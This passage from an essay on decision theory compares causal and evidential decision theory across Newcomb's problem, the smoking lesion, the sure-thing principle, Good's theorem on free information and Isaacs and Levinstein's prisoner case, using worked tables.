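U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

and CDT recommends one box. She would have to give less than 1 chance in 1,001 to being the simulation before it recommended both.

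EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. This is nearly twice the causal margin when the accuracy is close to 1, because EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what her counterpart does. The correlation is as strong as before, but the two theories now agree.

The two theories agree only if the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. If she cares only about herself, her choice affects her only if she is real, and CDT again recommends both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two agents have almost identical thoughts and neither can rule out being the real one. CDT also recommends both boxes to an agent who is sure that simulations aren't conscious, because she knows that she isn't one.

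Neal uses this case to explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is almost perfect. If only a simulation could achieve that accuracy, CDT recommends one-boxing too, so the intuition is not evidence for EDT. This explanation doesn't apply to the smoker's case, because the lesion involves no simulation, or to the predictor with two groups, where CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one.

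### Why one-boxers are richer

Evidential theorists can argue, as Ahmed and Price do in a passage Neal quotes, that one-boxing "has a better average return than the act that CDT recommends there". An agent with no reason to think she is exceptional should expect to do about as well as others who make the same choice. Ahmed and Price assume a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, but Neal notes that the argument should apply equally at 51 per cent, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

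The predictor with two groups shows where the difference comes from.

| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers average more overall because 73 per cent of them belong to the group whose boxes are always full, compared with 11 per cent of two-boxers. Lewis and James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, would therefore say that the overall averages don't measure the effect of taking one box.

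The smoker's case has the same pattern. Abstainers do better than smokers on average, yet Ahmed thinks someone in her position clearly should smoke. This is consistent if she knows about her craving, because among people with a craving the smokers do better. So the averages that matter to an evidential theorist are those for people with the same evidence as the agent. An agent who doesn't know her group in the table can only use the bottom row. But V already measures these averages, so the argument from average returns won't persuade anyone who doubts that V is the right guide.

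In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the averages also seem to favour CDT. The predictor makes one prediction for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if most people in it would take one box. Participants know that 80 per cent of them will make the same choice, but not which choice. If an agent thinks she is typical, her choice is evidence about the majority's, so EDT recommends taking one box. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

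An evidential theorist can reply by comparing many populations. Suppose the populations are all the same size, and most people take one box in half of them and both boxes in the other half. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal accepts a similar point about embezzlers who come from several groups. He still thinks each embezzler should take the extra $1,000, since she can't choose which group she comes from.

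He also gives a voting example in which EDT's advice is harder to accept. A conscientious liberal knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. If she votes, she should therefore expect higher turnout among her opponents, so EDT gives her a reason to stay home. CDT may also advise her not to vote, but only because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to change the result.

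### Whether she could have done better

Causal theorists object in turn that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always want the one-boxer to take both boxes, just as the doctor who had seen the smoker's scan would always tell her to smoke.

Ahmed replies with a two-stage game in which causal agents are open to the same complaint. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. Otherwise it is empty. The transparent box is empty in either case. After choosing and before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

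| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, both theories recommend betting that it was right, whichever boxes she has taken, so she ends up in the first or third row. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth row is $50 better than the first, and the second is $50 better than the third. Causal and evidential agents could both have done better, so Ahmed concludes that the complaint can't count against EDT alone.

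Neal answers that no ordinary predictor could run this game. A causal agent who compares whole plans rejects the first and third rows. Leaning towards either the second or the fourth makes the other look better, as with the two cities in Death in Damascus. Her final choice is therefore effectively random, and only a detailed simulation could predict it. If the predictor uses such a simulation, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box and betting that the prediction was right.

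This reply doesn't cover every causal agent, because some don't compare whole plans. An agent who foresees how she will bet compares only the first and third rows, and she can settle on either. For instance, the more confident she is that the predictor expected one box, the better taking one box looks to her. Neal doubts that a careful person would let her first impressions decide her choice this way, but if she did, a predictor might foresee that choice.

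Neal's main argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on this game. In a realistic case, the agent's choice and the prediction might be linked through her upbringing, her religion, the books she has read or countless other things. If she knew how they were linked, she would see that taking both boxes was better, whatever the link turned out to be. Neal concludes that she should take both even without knowing the link, just as a smoker should smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

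Ahmed rejects this step. The agent's act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns about the link, so he thinks different acts can be rational before and after she learns about it. Assuming that this change doesn't matter would mean assuming that EDT is false.

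## Whether an evidential agent would want to learn the mechanism

Ahmed holds that different acts can be rational before and after an agent learns what links her choice to the hidden state. If he is right, she may know in advance how learning this will change her mind. Suppose the smoker hasn't yet checked whether she craves cigarettes. If she checks, she will smoke whether or not she finds a craving, but if she doesn't check, she will abstain.

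### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility theory its classic form, called the rule she breaks the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew one party would win, and would also buy if he knew the other would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result.

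The principle needs a restriction. Without one, a student could argue that studying for tomorrow's test is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her argument fails because studying makes her more likely to pass. A causal theorist therefore applies the principle only when the act has no influence on the event. Smoking has no influence on craving, so on this view the smoker should smoke. An evidential theorist applies the principle only when the act is no evidence about the event. Smoking is strong evidence of a craving, so she doesn't apply it here.

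| | Craving | No craving |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −45 | −9.7 |
| Abstain | −50 | −14.7 |

Before she checks, abstaining has the higher V because 81 per cent of smokers have a craving, but only 5 per cent of abstainers do. Once she has checked, she compares both acts within the same column, where smoking is better by 5.

In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells asks whether a student who ought to study can do anything to make it the case that she ought not to. Wells suggests that nobody can "rationalize" slacking off in this way, but shows that if EDT is true, doing so is possible and sometimes even advisable. The smoker seems able to do the same. According to EDT she should abstain, but she already knows that observing her own craving would make smoking the right choice.

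### Whether she would pay not to look

Suppose first that looking gives no evidence about the lesion, and that she compares complete plans. "Look, then smoke" leaves her chance of cancer at 26 per cent and adds 5 units, so it scores −21.0. "Do not look, abstain" scores −16.5, so she would give up about 4.5 units to stay ignorant.

The plan "look, then abstain whatever I find" would also score −16.5 if abstaining remained equally good news. But after looking she will want to smoke, so she can't rely on herself to follow the plan. Not looking is useful to her as a way to commit herself to abstaining.

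The result changes if she can settle only whether to look, and must forecast what she will do afterwards. Let x be her probability of smoking if she doesn't look. Not looking tells her nothing about the lesion, so her chance of cancer stays at 26 per cent and

V(do not look) = 5x − 26

If she gives herself the population's 0.356 chance of smoking, not looking scores −24.2. Looking still scores −21.0, so she looks, and she would give up as many as 3.2 units to do so. If she is sure she would abstain, not looking scores −26 and she would give up as many as 5. Looking scores at least as well as not looking for every value of x.

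The two comparisons rest on different assumptions about her forecast. The plan scores −16.5 because abstaining is good news, which it can be only while she thinks she might well smoke. If she were certain that she would abstain without looking, abstaining would give her no new evidence, and the plan would score −26. To prefer ignorance, she has to judge the plan before she knows that she will follow it, which is hard for an agent who can do the arithmetic and knows that she follows EDT.

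She has a better reason to refuse if looking is bad news. People who want to smoke may look because they know that looking will lead them to smoke. In the extreme case, the people who look are exactly those who would have smoked anyway. Looking then scores −38.3 and not looking −16.5, even when she judges only the first step. More generally, if she is sure to abstain when uninformed, she refuses to look whenever looking raises her probability of cancer by more than 0.05, the same threshold that previously applied to smoking.

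### Good's theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out any preference for ignorance. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the result might change the choice. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Let e₁, e₂, … be the possible results of the observation. An agent who chooses now gets

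max over A of Σₖ Σᵢ P(eₖ & Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

and one who looks first expects

Σₖ max over A of Σᵢ P(eₖ & Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

The second agent picks the best act separately for each result, so she can't do worse than someone who picks one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. A government that gives each American state the tax scheme that works best there will raise total income at least as much as one that imposes a single scheme on the whole country.

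A causal smoker satisfies the theorem trivially. She smokes whatever she finds, so looking and not looking both score −21, and she is indifferent between them.

Skyrms makes the proof's assumptions explicit. The observation must not affect the states, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does by using it up. The agent must also be sure that she will update her beliefs properly and then maximize expected utility. Finally, the probabilities in the formulas must not vary with the act, an assumption that fails for EDT.

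The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* derives the conditions an evidential agent needs instead. One is that each result must be equally likely whether she looks or chooses any given act without looking. The smoker's case fails this condition, because the probability of a craving is 0.32 if she looks, 0.05 if she abstains without looking and 0.81 if she smokes without looking. Pruss (2026) accordingly uses EDT with Good's theorem only after assuming that the case is "non-Newcombian".

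In Skyrms's own example, an evidential agent is offered a free peek into Newcomb's opaque box. She refuses because she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Unlike the smoker, she can prefer ignorance without judging a whole plan, because the predictor has foreseen whether she would peek.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle than Good's: an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. A machine that checked whether the smoker had the craving and then carried out her instructions could not harm her, because she could instruct it to make her abstain either way. If she checks for herself, she effectively loses that option.

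### Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but think Newcomb's problem is a poor case for showing it. The right answer there is disputed, and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They are also not much troubled by an evidential agent who pays $1 to avoid being told what the box contains, because she is preventing her later self from making a choice that she now considers worse.

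In their own case, no later choice depends on the payment. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails and release him if it lands heads. Before he learns his fate, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

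If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does, he must be the kind of person who pays, so this may be a second-round flash that he rigged himself, which makes red weaker evidence of tails. The effect is easiest to see if we count flashes among 200 prisoners who never pay and 200 who always do, with half of each group facing torture.

| | Red flashes seen by those facing torture | Red flashes seen by those facing release | Share of red flashes followed by torture |
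|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Always pay | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

Paying adds nine red flashes on each side, which makes a red flash weaker evidence of torture. John pays at most $2 for a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of torture, so under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. Yet 100 prisoners in each group suffer torture. Both CDT and functional decision theory recommend keeping the money.

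Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false alarms, which make each warning less worrying. An evidential agent wouldn't buy the false alarms today, since they wouldn't reduce her risk of a migraine. But when a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them in the past. John's payment is evidence that he has already paid.

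### What an evidentialist can reply

One reply is to dispute John's probabilities by appealing to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, according to which facts about where an agent is in time should not affect her beliefs about what the world is like. On this view, John learns only that at least one flash is red when he sees red. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that most philosophers reject the thesis, and that a small change to the story makes it irrelevant. If a second coin toss determines which flash is bright and which is dim, John never has the same experience twice, and the figures of 0.867 and 0.9 follow on all the major views about such evidence.

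The tickle defence doesn't help John. His beliefs and desires matter only through what he does on seeing red, and he is certain he does the same thing in both rounds. Even a slip today would be evidence of a matching slip in the other round.

Requiring that choices be ratifiable helps more. If we suppose that John will pay, his probability of torture is fixed at 0.867 and he would do better to keep the dollar, so paying isn't ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes forbids every available act and because their target is EDT in its classic form.

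Ahmed questions whether EDT is like an ostrich. He thinks a theory deserves the comparison if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend taking the pill, since doing so would be no evidence that things were going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but say that their objection doesn't depend on how anyone defines "ostrich".

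An evidentialist could also point out that EDT gives the right advice before the first flash. The chance of torture is then 50 per cent whether or not John is a payer, and payers lose money, so EDT would recommend that he bind himself never to pay. This is probably the best reply, but it requires her to judge policies in advance instead of acts when the time comes. If she sticks to acts, she has to defend counting red flashes instead of prisoners, which is difficult when each unlucky prisoner is tortured only once, however many flashes he sees.

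### Whether CDT escapes the charge

A causal agent keeps her dollar in John's cell and has no reason to avoid learning about her craving. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general if the information is free and reveals only which state the agent is in. But Maher's *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990) shows that CDT too can recommend against a free observation when the act of observing is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

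*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example. An agent must take a black or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if the prediction was that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if the prediction was that she wouldn't. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor predicted this and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by her current probabilities. As a causal agent, she would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to see the weather.

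Maher also shows that CDT never recommends against free observation if the agent can control her future choices. With that control, the agent in this example could look out of the window and still take the white box. Refusing to look is therefore like paying to keep Newcomb's box closed, since both prevent a later choice that she now thinks is worse. CDT is not open to the stronger charge that it recommends paying for better news when no later choice is at stake.

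Ahmed and Salow describe a problem case for followers of both theories. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Someone who looks will therefore think the number is two-thirds likely to be even when it is odd, and two-thirds likely to be odd when it is even. If she can bet on either, paying 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it wins, she will always buy the losing bet. The case depends on a disputed view of perception, on which she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If that view is right, free information can do harm even when no act is evidence of anything hidden.

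### Putting off the discovery in repeated play

Suppose the smoker has ten rounds left. Whether she has the craving is fixed for life, and a single look would tell her. Each cigarette is worth 5 units, and any cancer comes at the end. She scores complete plans in which she abstains for some number of rounds before looking, then looks and smokes in all the rest. She treats each abstention before looking as evidence about the craving, just as she would a stranger's, so each one makes it less likely that she has the craving.

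| Rounds of ignorance | Probability of cancer | Score over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 16.5% | 28.5 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 25.1 |
| 3 | 14.7% | 20.3 |

Her best plan is to abstain for one round without looking, then look and smoke from then on. This holds however many rounds there are, because the first abstention gives her nearly all the good news available. Her probability of cancer can't fall below the 14.7 per cent for people without a craving, and she gives up a cigarette in every further round she waits. If a cigarette were worth only 1 unit, she would wait two rounds. She looks at once if she discounts the first abstention because she knows it came from a calculation, or if she judges only whether to look today.

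A population of new people who read the previous round's figures may also wait one round before looking. In the opening round, abstainers have a cancer rate of 16.5 per cent, so staying ignorant and abstaining seems better than looking and smoking. Once everyone abstains, apart from the 3 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of others who smoke by mistake, the abstainers' rate rises to 25.7 per cent. Staying ignorant then scores −25.7 against −21 for looking, again provided that looking is no evidence about the lesion. Because abstaining was good news only while other people smoked, people whom the general figures would have kept abstaining permanently now want to know whether they have a craving.

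In Newcomb's problem, the delay can last forever. If the predictor foresees each morning whether the agent will peek, refusing to peek always has the higher V, and her own record will confirm this.

The smoker would have less reason to avoid information if she could bind her later self. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that a follower of EDT would choose to turn herself into an agent that looks for evidence about whose choices had been correlated with her decision, and uses it to decide whom to benefit. The smoker could do something similar by making a binding promise to abstain in the first round. If the promise were as good a sign as the abstention itself, she could look at her craving immediately without losing anything.
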